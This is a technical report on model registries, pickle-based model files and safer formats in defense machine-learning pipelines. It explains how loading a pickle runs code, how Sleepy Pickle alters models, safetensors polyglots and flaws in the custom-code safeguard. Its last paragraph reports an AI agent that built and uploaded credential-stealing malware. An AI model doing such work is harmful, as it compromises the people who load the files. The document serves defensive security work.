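# Model registries and serialized model files in defense machine-learning pipelines

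## Trained models, model registries and the route to fielding

A model registry is a service that stores trained machine-learning models and records their versions, test results and approvals. A team that retrains a model every few weeks soon has dozens of near-identical folders, and the registry shows which one passed its tests and which one is in use. The registry is part of a machine learning operations (MLOps) pipeline, the automated steps that train, test, store, approve, deploy and monitor a model. Armed forces now run such pipelines for tasks like finding mines, so a model from a registry may end up in a sensor or a weapon.

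Between training and use, the model exists only as files. Someone who can alter those files, or alter which files a device receives, can change what the device does without modifying the rest of its software.

### What training leaves behind

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each feature of an input influences the output. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes training as adjusting the weights until the model's outputs come close to the correct answers for a set of examples.

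To use a model's weights, a program also needs a configuration, which sets out how the layers of the network fit together and what size of input they expect. A classifier needs a label list to turn its numerical outputs into names. Most models also need preprocessing code, for instance to shrink a camera frame and rescale its brightness as in training. Together these files make up the model artifact.

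During training, a model exists as objects in a server's memory, which are lost when the training program stops. Engineers therefore serialize the model, turning the objects into bytes in a file that another program can later deserialize, or rebuild into objects. Chaudhuri and colleagues give two uses for this. Periodic saves, or checkpoints, let a crashed training run resume from the last good point, and engineers can move a saved model to other machines, which matters because the hardware that trains a model generally differs from the hardware that runs it. Some file formats hold only the weights, others add a description of the computation, and pickle, Python's built-in format, stores instructions that can call functions when a program loads the file.

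Nobody can check a weights file by reading it, as a reviewer can with source code, because the weights are a long run of numbers in binary form. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that people learn what a model does only by observing it on a small fraction of all possible inputs. Two files of the same size and layout can hold very different models, so people who handle the files have to rely on names, records and calculated checks to tell them apart.

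MLflow is an open-source platform for tracking and storing models. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes it as one of the most widely used. MLflow saves each model as a folder. For a simple model built with the Python library scikit-learn, the folder contains a pickle file with the model itself, three files that list the software the model depends on, and a short text file named MLmodel. The MLmodel file records which file holds the model and which Python module should load it, so its contents affect what code runs when the model is loaded. It may also contain a "signature". In MLflow, this is a description of the model's inputs and outputs, unlike a digital signature, which lets a recipient check who approved a file.

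### An invented example: ship detector, version 7

The ship detector used as an example from here on is invented. It runs on a small maritime drone and finds vessels in video from the drone's camera. Version 7 consists of three files:

- a weights file with 10 million numbers, which at four bytes each takes up about 40 megabytes;
- a configuration file, which gives the layout of the network, the image size, the scaling of pixel values, and the confidence score below which the drone ignores a detection;
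- a label list of four lines: cargo ship, fishing boat, patrol boat, buoy.

The drone's own software does the preprocessing, following the settings in the configuration file. The network outputs only a position on the label list. Output 3 means "patrol boat" because "patrol boat" is on the third line. If someone swaps the second and third lines, the drone will report fishing boats as patrol boats, even though the weights file has not changed. Approval of version 7 therefore has to cover all three files.

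### The parts of a registry

Armed forces publish little about the registries they use, so MLflow serves here as an example of the general design. A defense registry may run different software with stricter settings.

MLflow's *Architecture Overview* divides the system into a database, a file store and a server in front of both. The database, or backend store, holds names, versions and labels. The file store, or artifact store, holds the model files, because weights are too large for the database and fit better in cheap bulk storage such as Amazon S3. Someone working alone can do without the server, but a larger team needs it for shared access and access control.

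In the database, the ship detector would be a registered model with its own name. MLflow gives each model added under that name the next version number. People can attach key-value tags to a version, such as "validation_status: approved", and such a tag may be all that marks the version as approved. The tag is ordinary text that an authorized account can set with a single command, and nothing in it ties the approval to a test report or to a particular set of bytes.

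A sample version record in MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, with a timestamp from February 2020, has eleven fields, including the name, the version number, the training run and a "source", which is the location of the folder that holds the model files. No field holds a digest, a short value that a hash function computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. With a record like this, a reader can look up where version 7 is supposed to be but cannot check that the files there are still the ones the testers used.

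An alias adds another step between a model's approval and the file that gets loaded. It is a movable label, such as "approved", that points to one version of a model. A program can load a model from MLflow with `models:/ship-detector/7`, which names the version, or with `models:/ship-detector@approved`, which returns whatever version the alias points to at that moment. If someone moves the alias to version 8, the next load by alias fetches version 8. Teams like this because they can update a model without changing the application that uses it. It also means that moving a label can amount to deploying a model. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* similarly defines an alias as a mutable, named reference to a version.

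Who may write to each part depends heavily on how an administrator configures the system. A new MLflow server accepts connections only from its own machine. Once a team opens it to others, it needs accounts and permissions, and an administrator must first enable authentication, according to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. Accounts then receive permission levels. READ lets a person see a model, EDIT lets them update it, and MANAGE also lets them delete it and control access to it.

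Until MLflow 3.17, permission on a registered model carried over to every version of that model. Administrators can now set version permissions separately from model permissions, but only for versions as a class. They cannot write a rule that freezes version 7 of a ship detector and leaves version 8 open for work.

Access to stored model files depends on how the server is configured. By default, the server holds the storage credentials and transfers files for users. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* warns that everyone with access to the server then shares its access to the stored files. Alternatively, users' programs can hold storage credentials and read and write the files directly. This avoids the overhead of sending large files through the server, but the MLflow documentation says it might not be good practice for security governance. In this arrangement, the registry's permissions protect only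 its records, so access to the files is controlled solely by the storage system's own permissions. The server checks each new model version's source address against a list of allowed locations only if an administrator sets this up.

Automated jobs can also have write access to the registry. A training job needs an account that can register new versions, and an automated deployment job may need one that can move aliases. Storage and database administrators can usually change the registry's underlying data without going through the registry. For the ship detector, a full list of those able to affect what the drone receives would include all of these, and would probably be longer than the list of people the program office thinks of as approving models.

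### From training to the device

OpenSSF divides the MLOps cycle into nine stages, from planning and data preparation to serving and monitoring. The part that concerns a finished model file is shorter, and for version 7 it might run as follows.

A contractor's engineers train the detector on labeled images of ships, save checkpoints and choose the best one. To register it, a program in their pipeline uploads the three files to the file store and creates a record in the database, and the registry assigns the number 7. The history may already have gaps because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues observe, training often consists of ad hoc steps that nobody records in one place.

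Next, a test team fetches version 7, loads it on a test server and runs it on images that the engineers kept out of training. The team measures how many ships the model finds and how often it raises false alarms. An official reviews the results and approves the model for a stated use, such as daytime surveillance of a harbor approach. Someone sets the tag and points the "approved" alias at version 7. Version 7 is now the validated model, meaning the exact version that passed the tests and was approved.

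A model's version number can change between development and production. Many teams keep separate areas for the two, and MLflow has a command that copies a version from one registered model to another, where it becomes the latest version. Version 7 in development could therefore become version 3 in production, even though the bytes are identical.

The drone's computer is small, so an engineer converts the model before it ships. Quantization, a common conversion, replaces the weights with low-precision integers. If each weight shrinks from four bytes to one, the file shrinks from 40 megabytes to 10. The converted file will not match the tested one byte for byte, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat the converted file as a new artifact that needs its own record of origin.

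The files then travel over a network, by radio link or on a hand-carried drive. The drone's software loads them, rebuilds the model in memory and starts feeding it video. By then, at least three computers have loaded some form of version 7 since training ended: the test server, the conversion machine and the drone.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, notes in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that different teams typically handle training, adaptation and deployment, with the models kept in separate storage in between. It warns that if storage permissions are loose or signing is poor, a malicious insider could alter the stored weights and affect many downstream applications without detection. The Coalition was writing about large language models, which are far bigger than a ship detector, but the handovers are much the same.

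### What differs in defense

Commercial pipelines share many of these features, but three conditions are more pronounced in military pipelines, and each affects how much a registry can control.

Contractors and government staff share the work. Five commercial vendors each contributed an essential component to the Navy's pipeline for detecting underwater targets, according to Verdict (2024). Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that one of them, Domino Data Lab, and its partners would continue to develop, deploy and retrain models for the Navy's underwater drones. *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) reported that the Army has also brought in industry partners to build a way of delivering models to tactical formations. In arrangements like these, accounts that can write to the pipeline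 may belong to several organizations, each with its own hiring checks and computers.

Network connections vary in quality, and some networks have no outside connection. The Army's Project Linchpin sends models to both cloud environments and battlefield networks, according to European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025). Army slides from CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information center, call for models optimized for each sensor. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes computing and network resources that vary widely with the tactical environment. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a request to outside developers for maritime detection models, lists constrained hardware and over-the-air deployment as problems, which the invented ship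 detector also faces.

On a disconnected network, the drone's operators cannot check the registry to see which version is current. They have a copy of the files and whatever records came with it. If the official withdraws approval of version 7, the operators will not find out until someone tells them.

Devices may also go a long time between updates. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that model updates for Navy underwater drones used to take six months, and that an exercise in the fall of 2023 cut this to a few days. One exercise does not establish how long routine updates take. When updates take six months, a wrong model may stay on a drone for a whole deployment. Cutting that to a few days creates a different security risk, because files change hands far more often and reviewers have less time for each version.

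### Two kinds of harm

A bad model file can do damage in two quite different ways.

A malicious model file can attack the computer that loads it. The file contains, or causes the loader to run, instructions unrelated to recognizing ships. Chaudhuri and colleagues recount that in 2023 and early 2024 several publicly shared models turned out to be malicious, with functions that could steal data or let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Any machine that loads the file is at risk, not only the drone, so a harmful version 7 could compromise the test server before anyone had measured its accuracy, and from there perhaps reach the registry.

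A file can also load normally but contain the wrong model. The drone then runs a different detector from the one the official approved, perhaps one that overlooks a certain type of boat. OpenSSF gives the example of an insider who swaps a verified model for a compromised one just before it goes into production. This can also happen by accident, and a mistyped version number would be enough to cause it. Chaudhuri and colleagues list the risk that developers may deploy an inadequately tested model because they received a different one than they expected.

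The same attacker could attempt both, but the defenses differ. A scanner inspects a model file for signs of malicious content, so it would not detect a file that holds only the wrong numbers. Comparing the file's digest with that of the approved file would expose the swap, provided the approved digest came from somewhere the attacker could not write to. This comparison would not help if version 7 already contained malicious code when the official approved it, because the drone's file would match the approved one.

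## How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file runs it. Comments in the source code of Python's pickletools module define a pickle as a program for a virtual "pickle machine", which builds a Python object step by step. Most file formats describe data instead, and the program that opens the file determines how that data is used.

Many trained models contain such a program because PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, saves and loads models with pickle by default, according to its *Serialization semantics*. Pickle suited researchers because it comes with Python and can store almost any Python object, so one command saves the weights along with training settings and custom classes. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that pickle remains common on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub.

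A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. One folder holds the raw numbers, and a file named `data.pkl` holds the pickle program that arranges them into a model. For the ship detector, nearly all of the 40 megabytes would be raw numbers. Someone could add instructions to the program without changing any weights.

### The pickle machine

The pickle machine is part of Python. It runs the instructions in the file, called opcodes, once each and in order until it reaches `STOP`. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It works mainly on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to and remove from at the top. It also has a memo, which stores numbered values so the machine can build an object once and use it in several places.

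*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) reports that about half of the opcodes just push data onto the stack. If an engineer pickled the ship detector's label list, the file would contain instructions to push an empty list, push the four names and append them to the list. Those instructions can only build a list, which the loader returns at `STOP` because it is on top of the stack.

A model also contains objects for which the machine has no instructions of its own, such as the layers of a network. To rebuild them, it uses functions and classes from elsewhere in Python. These opcodes do most of that work:

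- `GLOBAL` imports a named function or class and pushes it onto the stack. Newer files often use a variant called `STACK_GLOBAL`.
- `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.
- `NEWOBJ` creates an object of a given class, usually without running the class's normal setup method.
- `BUILD` sets an object's attributes, either by copying in saved values or by calling a method that the class provides for this purpose.

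The `REDUCE` opcode can call any Python function that `GLOBAL` has fetched. The comments in Python's source code describe the pickle machine as having no function calls, but that is true only in the sense that a pickle program cannot define its own functions. The security company Trail of Bits identifies `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE` in *Never a dill moment* (2021) as the opcodes that let a pickle program escape an otherwise very limited machine. It adds that `GLOBAL` can be dangerous alone, because importing a module runs that module's code.

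### A harmless call, step by step

Suppose someone adds a call to `print`, the Python function that displays text, in front of the instructions that rebuild version 7. The loader would go through these steps:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` builtins print | Finds the function `print` | `print` |
| Push the text "loading" | Adds the text | `print`, "loading" |
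| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, ("loading") |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `print`, so the word appears on the screen, and pushes the empty result | empty result |
| `POP` | Discards the result | nothing |
| The original instructions | Rebuild the detector | version 7 |
| `STOP` | Returns the detector | nothing |

The program that requested version 7 receives a working version 7. `STOP` returns only the object on top of the stack, even if some earlier calls contributed nothing to it.

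Trail of Bits demonstrated this with Fickling, its tool for examining and editing pickle files. Its researchers added a "Hello World!" message to a pickled list. When they loaded the file, Python displayed the message and then returned the original list.

The machine treats `print` like any other name, so an ordinary loader will also fetch functions from Python's standard library that run text as Python code or pass a command to the operating system. Calling one of these functions may display nothing, so someone who checks only that the model loads and works would have no reason to suspect the call.

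### How `__reduce__` writes a call into the file

The pickle format includes function calls because the pickle module has no built-in way to rebuild objects of every class a programmer might invent. A programmer can specify how to rebuild them by giving the class a method named `__reduce__`.

According to Python's *pickle* documentation, `__reduce__` normally returns a function, its arguments and, optionally, saved values to restore afterwards. When someone saves an object, Python runs `__reduce__` and writes the result to the file as instructions: a `GLOBAL` to identify the function, the arguments, a `REDUCE` to call the function and, if there are saved values, a `BUILD` to restore them. When someone loads the file, Python follows these instructions and calls the function.

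Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library with a class for arrays of weights. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, along with the file's name. Loading a model built from these arrays calls that function, as the library's developers intended.

Loading a pickle can require a function call even when the data is very simple. One trace in Python's source code shows a three-letter byte string saved in an early version of the format, and the resulting pickle imports a text-encoding function and calls it. A function call in a model file is therefore no evidence of an attack. A reviewer has to know which function the file calls, with what arguments, and whether a model of that kind needs it.

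The file stores the function's name and module but not its code, so loading fails unless the loading computer already has the function. The function doesn't have to be related to the class. `__reduce__` runs on the computer that saves the object, and it can return `print` instead of a function that rebuilds a layer. A person with a tool such as Fickling can also skip `__reduce__` and edit the instructions in a finished file.

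### Before the first image

A program must call a load function to get a detector model before it can pass the model an image. The `REDUCE` calls happen inside the load function, so they finish before the model receives any input. An accuracy test therefore cannot protect the computer that runs it.

An error does not undo earlier steps. If the tenth instruction makes a call and the twentieth fails, the loader stops with an error, but the call has already happened. If version 7 crashes on loading, a test team can't conclude that the file did nothing.

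Some code may run after the file is loaded. In one attack that Kellas and colleagues set out to prevent, the pickle replaces a method of the model with a reference to the attacker's code, which runs when someone uses the model.

Storing, copying or hashing a pickle file does not run the code in it, so a registry server that only stores and forwards pickle files is not at risk from that code. Python's documentation recommends pickletools for examining an untrusted pickle, since it lists the file's instructions without executing them.

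### A long history of warnings

Python's developers knew about the problem long before anyone shared neural networks as pickles. The *Security* page for Python 2.2 already advised against unpickling text of doubtful origin. At the time, the loader called only functions marked as safe.

Python 2.3 dropped pickle's safety check in 2003. According to Python's design document, the check gave "a false sense of security" because nobody had done the audit needed to show that it worked, and known bugs made it easy to bypass. In a message that January to the Python-Dev thread *new features for 2.3?*, pickle's author wrote that he had not designed the module with safety in mind. The current documentation opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

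Machine learning made that advice harder to follow, because people now routinely load files made by strangers. Trail of Bits alerted model developers to the old problem in 2021. None of the machine-learning libraries it inspected limited which functions a pickle could call. It also built a demonstration PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server.

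Researchers reported their concerns to PyTorch in January 2021. The maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. PyTorch has since moved closer to the researchers' position. Its *Security Policy* for version 2.6 states that "Pytorch models are programs", and from that version on the load function uses a restricted loader by default.

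Attackers have used the method too. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that, when loaded, downloaded software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. For their experiments, Kellas and colleagues collected 82 malicious models and pickle programs that two scanners had found on the same hub. These cases show that the attack works in practice, but not how often such files reach a defense registry.

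### From write access to running code

The security argument against pickle has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A pickle file can call any function available on the computer that loads it.
2. Loading the file makes those calls with the privileges of the account that loads it.
3. Whoever can write the file can therefore do anything that account can do.

Python's ordinary pickle loader imports whatever function or class the file names. Python's documentation shows how a programmer can replace the step that looks up names so that the loader accepts only a short list of them, but how well such lists work in practice is a separate question. A computer with very little software has fewer functions to call, but a normal Python installation already includes enough to run arbitrary code.

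Code in a pickle file runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, because the pickle machine runs inside that program and under the same account. The code can read any file the account can read, use its network connections and find passwords held in the program's memory. It does not automatically gain administrator rights. If the account can read only the model folder and a camera feed, the code is initially limited to those and must exploit a second weakness to reach anything else.

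An administrator who grants write access to model storage in effect grants the ability to run code on every machine that loads those models with an ordinary loader, unless something checks the files' bytes first. For example, a training job's account may seem able only to upload models, but a pickle uploaded from that account can run code on the test server when the server loads it.

### "Our own files are trusted"

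One objection is that the warnings concern files from strangers, whereas a defense registry holds files made by known engineers. This has some merit, because the known malicious files come from a public hub where anyone can open an account. If one team trains a model from scratch and nobody else can write to its storage, loading its own pickle adds little risk.

A model file registered under a trusted engineer's name may still be unsafe to load, because someone else may have changed it. The Python documentation warns against unpickling files that someone could have tampered with, as well as files from untrusted sources. Everyone with write access to a registry can tamper with its files, and so can anyone who steals one of their passwords.

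An internal model file may also derive from an outside model. Engineers often start from a public model and train it further, and Kellas and colleagues note that companies access public hubs both directly and through internal mirrors. If the ship detector began as a general image model from such a mirror, loading that first file could have run a stranger's code on the training server, even though the contractor's engineers later saved version 7.

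Training clusters can also be open to intruders through the parts of PyTorch that spread training over several computers. These parts do not check who is connecting, according to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user doing the training. An intruder could then alter a checkpoint without an account on the registry.

PyTorch's maintainers have a policy that programs built during their own routine testing should not run anywhere with access to sensitive information, because someone could have corrupted the shared cache used to build them. They build official releases on a fresh machine without the cache. A defense program could reasonably apply the same caution to models.

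### "We load it in a sandbox"

Another safeguard is to load the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. PyTorch recommends this for untrusted models. A sandbox that has no network connection, contains no passwords, and is deleted automatically after each use would block much of what the malicious files on Hugging Face are written to do.

The protection depends on how well the sandbox is built. PyTorch warns in its guidance for TorchServe, software for running models on a server, that loading an untrusted model inside a container does not guarantee isolation. A container shares the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core or a careless setting can let code escape to the host. A virtual machine generally provides a stronger barrier.

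A sandbox for testing version 7 needs the test images and some way to return a score. Malicious code inside the sandbox could read the images and falsify the score even if it could not escape.

The code could also change the detector itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique in which code in the file alters the model as it loads. The attack targets the people who rely on the model and may not damage the host computer. A sandbox does not prevent this, because the user takes the altered model out of it.

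A pickle file that passes a sandbox test may behave differently on another machine. Trail of Bits noted in 2021 that code run during loading could change a model according to the time of day, the computer's name or its network address. The same file could then produce a sound detector on a test server and a faulty one on a drone. Both copies of the file would have the same digest because their bytes would be identical.

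Sandboxing is worth doing because it limits what an attacker can do with the loading process's permissions. Loading a malicious pickle file can still run the attacker's code, and sandboxing protects only the machines that use it.

### The ship detector on three computers

The harm a malicious version 7 could do depends on which machine someone loads it on. Armed forces publish little about how they set up these machines, so the details below are plausible assumptions about the invented program.

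The training server loads a model when engineers resume from a checkpoint or start from an existing model. The account that runs training needs to read the labeled ship images, which may be classified, and the contractor's code. It may also have a password for registering new model versions. Malicious code could send the images out if the server can reach an outside network. On a disconnected network, it could still alter the training data or the next checkpoint, so version 8 might be compromised before anyone registered it.

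The registry's test worker, the machine that automatically tests each new version, may load files from many teams. Its account can read the held-out test images and probably write results to the registry. If it can also set tags, code in a loaded file could mark its own model as approved. If the worker stays on between jobs, code from version 7 could also remain in memory until another team's model is loaded. PyTorch keeps important passwords off its own long-running build machines because of this risk, according to its policy. Using a fresh worker for each test, with no password for the registry, would remove most of the benefit to an attacker. A separate program could then collect the score and write it to the record, although the score might still be false.

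On the drone, the code could reach fewer passwords and fewer of other people's files, but it could probably read the camera feed and change the detections that the drone reports. Its access to the radio or the steering would depend on whether these run on the same computer and under the same account.

The drone may never run the pickle, because the engineer who shrinks version 7 for the drone's small computer may also convert it to a format that needs no Python. The pickle's instructions do not survive the conversion, but they run on the conversion machine, which has to load the original file. Code there could alter the weights just before the engineer exports them, and the drone would then receive the altered weights in a file that contains no malicious instructions.

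## File formats that limit code, and what they leave open

Engineers can avoid pickle's main danger by saving a model in a format whose loader cannot call functions named in the file. Several formats work this way, including safetensors, which is now the default for sharing models on Hugging Face. The formats differ in how much a file can make the loading program do.

### From stored programs to plain numbers

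In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 model formats by whether an attacker could inject code through them. They rated pickle and four similar Python formats as insecure, and the TensorFlow and Keras formats as potentially insecure. They rated the rest, including ONNX, GGUF and safetensors, as secure based on what was known in 2024.

The list leaves out TorchScript, a PyTorch format that also stores a program. The program is written in a subset of Python, and PyTorch's interpreter runs it, so it can use only the operations PyTorch provides.

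Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a description of standard layers and their weights. Developers can also add a Lambda layer, which holds a custom Python function. Zhao and colleagues trace the risk in older Keras files to this layer, because Keras stores the function as compiled Python code. Newer versions block such functions by default, but researchers have found ways around that check.

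TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph, which specifies operations and the order in which numbers pass through them. Some TensorFlow operations read and write files, so a graph can do more than arithmetic. TFLite is a related, more compact format for phones and other small devices. Promptfoo, a company that makes a model scanner, found a TFLite file with operators that could read and write files and run Python. These operators belong to an optional part of the TFLite software, so engineers can leave them out when building a drone.

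ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, also stores a graph, but its standard operators only compute on arrays of numbers. GGUF stores a language model's weights, settings and text, and the program that loads the file already contains the code for each supported model design. A safetensors file holds only named arrays and a short text header.

| Format | Contents | Can loading or running the file execute its author's code? | Known weaknesses | Typical use |
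|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions that rebuild Python objects | Yes, with any function on the machine | Calls happen before the model's first input | PyTorch checkpoints, scikit-learn models |
| TorchScript | Weights and a program | Yes, within PyTorch's operations | The program needs review | PyTorch models in C++ applications |
| Keras | Layers, settings and weights | Yes, if the loader accepts custom functions | Lambda layers, flaws in the check that blocks them | Research and training |
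| SavedModel | Graph and weights | Only through TensorFlow's operations | Operations that reach files, custom operators | Servers |
| TFLite | Compact graph and weights | Only through operators in the device's software | Optional operators that reach files or Python | Phones, small drones, microcontrollers |
| ONNX | Graph and weights | No, unless the user installs custom operators | Parser errors, altered graphs | Conversion, edge accelerators |
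| GGUF | Weights, settings and text | No | Chat templates, unread bytes, parser errors | Language models on laptops and small computers |
| Safetensors | Arrays and a text header | No | Needs a separate configuration and sometimes code | Storing and sharing weights |

A model may pass through several of these formats. The contractor could register the ship detector's weights as safetensors, and an engineer could then convert them to ONNX or TFLite for the drone.

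### Safetensors, byte by byte

The library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, sets out the format in a few lines:

- The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, with its least significant byte first. N is the length of the header.
- The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a common text notation for names and values. It must begin with `{`. For each array it gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where the array's data starts and ends.
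- The remaining bytes are the numbers themselves.

A programmer writing on Zenn opened the file of SmolLM-135M, a small language model, and printed its header size and the details of its first array. The header is 30,368 bytes long and follows 8 other bytes, so the weights begin after byte 30,376. The first array has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, for a total of 113,246,208 bytes. The header places the array at positions 0 to 113,246,208, counted from the start of the weights. A loader can check that the two sizes match before it reads any weights.

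After the check, the loader copies the bytes into memory or maps them from disk. It never looks up a function by name. According to an early version of the documentation, Docs.rs' *safetensors 0.2.8*, the header may also contain free text under the key `__metadata__`, but the loader only returns that text. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives a hard limit of 100 megabytes for the whole header.

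The ship detector's 10 million weights take up 40,000,000 bytes, so its safetensors file must be exactly 8 + N + 40,000,000 bytes long, where N is the length of the header in bytes. The configuration and the label list remain separate files.

### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library before they made it their default. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes how two consultants reviewed one version of the code over five days in March 2023. The consultants read the source, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved random arrays and loaded them back.

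The safetensors audit produced ten findings, none of high severity. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

One medium-severity finding matters a great deal for a registry. The library checked that the arrays followed one another without gaps, but not that they filled the file. Someone could append a second file in another format and produce a polyglot, a single file that is valid in two formats. The report by Dahlgren and colleagues is itself a polyglot that opens as a PDF and unzips into four sample safetensors polyglots. A test server might read such a file as a safetensors model while another program reads it as a Keras model. The test team would then have approved one model while the other program ran a different one,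 even though the digests matched.

The auditors found a related ambiguity in the header. If a header lists the same array name twice, the official library rejects the file, but Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different numbers from the same file.

Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings by the end of April 2023, and the library now refuses a file with extra data at the end. Some of the other fixes were weaker. Hugging Face addressed duplicate names by improving the documentation, which helps only if other developers follow it. It also added a warning and a confirmation step to a script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors, but the script still had to load the original pickle, so the conversion machine remained at risk. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security startup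 HiddenLayer also demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors, starting with a malicious PyTorch model.

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing the JSON header with a stricter binary one and adding a version number and an identifying mark at the start of the file. In Hugging Face's 2026 description, the safetensors format still has a JSON header. The audit covered only Hugging Face's library, but many programs read safetensors files with their own code.

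### What "safe format" means

Here, a format is safe if no file in it, valid or malformed, can make a correct loader run instructions chosen by the file's author. Safetensors, GGUF, and ONNX without custom operators meet this definition. Pickle does not, and neither do Keras files when the loader accepts custom functions.

The definition covers only a single file, but a model artifact is usually a folder. It also covers only loading, though other software may later act on text from the file. Finally, it assumes that the loader works correctly, and real loaders have bugs. Attackers and researchers have exploited all of these gaps.

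### Code shipped beside the weights

A safetensors file stores a model's arrays but not the instructions for combining them into a network. For common designs, the loading library has the necessary code. Developers of a new design often put Python files in the same repository as the weights, and a setting in `config.json` specifies which of them Hugging Face's transformers library should use. The user must allow this code to run by loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. Python then runs the files with all the user's permissions, whatever format the weights are in.

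*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common custom loading code is on five public hubs by counting repositories that had a "custom code" tag or Python files whose names mark them as loading code.

| Hub | Share with custom loading code | Repositories with such code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
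| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

These counts are approximate. They include any repository with a suitably named file, even if its model would load without that file. They also include everything on OpenMMLab, because that hub has its own loading library. OpenMMLab is still relevant to the ship detector, since its models mainly do object detection and other vision tasks.

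The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of them leftover scripts that would not run when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues traced function calls, starting from the files that a loader imports first, and found that 67,009 files could run during loading. They then searched those files with three tools that look for insecure programming and a fourth that looks for known malware patterns.

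The results point to careless code more than to attacks. The tool Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there concerned a minor habit in how programmers check for errors. Another tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%. Most of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe deserialization, so code beside a model may itself load a pickle. The malware patterns mostly matched harmless file types and checks for virtual machines. Python programs can choose what to run while they are running, so the tracing may have missed some code.

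As of October 2025, none of the five hubs fully isolated custom code in a sandbox. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought the setting only let a program load descriptive data. The researchers caution that private registries may differ, and no comparable count exists for defense registries.

### Flaws in the custom-code safeguard

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent these files from running. In 2026, researchers showed that in several versions of Hugging Face's libraries it did not.

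In transformers, an attacker could take over a machine by setting one field in `config.json`, a file that most people would treat as settings. The field made the library fetch and run outside code during an ordinary load. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* reports that the exposure lasted about six months, from August 2025 to March 2026, on machines that also had the kernels add-on package. However, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Halo Security's *LightGlue Model Loading Vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another flaw in the same library that affected loading one type of image-matching model.

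The security company Zafran found a group of flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Zaban and Shani (2026) report in *FaceHugger* that the library is installed about 200,000 times a day. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another.

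Attackers could exploit that separation because the check overlooked one file name, as Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* explains. They could also change the repository between the check and the load, a gap that Zafran measured at about 0.3 seconds. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes this as loading from a folder that can change after the library has validated it.

Another variant is more relevant to disconnected networks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the library ran the check while downloading a model, so any route that skipped the download also skipped the check. Mascellino reports that loading from a local copy was one such route. A team that carried a model onto an isolated network on a drive would have loaded it this way. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Teams on an isolated network get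 that fix only when someone carries the new version across.

### A model with no weights

A case from November 2026 shows that an attacker can deliver malicious code without putting it in the weights file. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, found a new Hugging Face account offering what looked like a version of a well-known language model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the model's `config.json` pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker's own repository. The attacker had also put the same code in two pickle files. An AI agent built and uploaded the model, then published its own keys by testing the model on its own machine.

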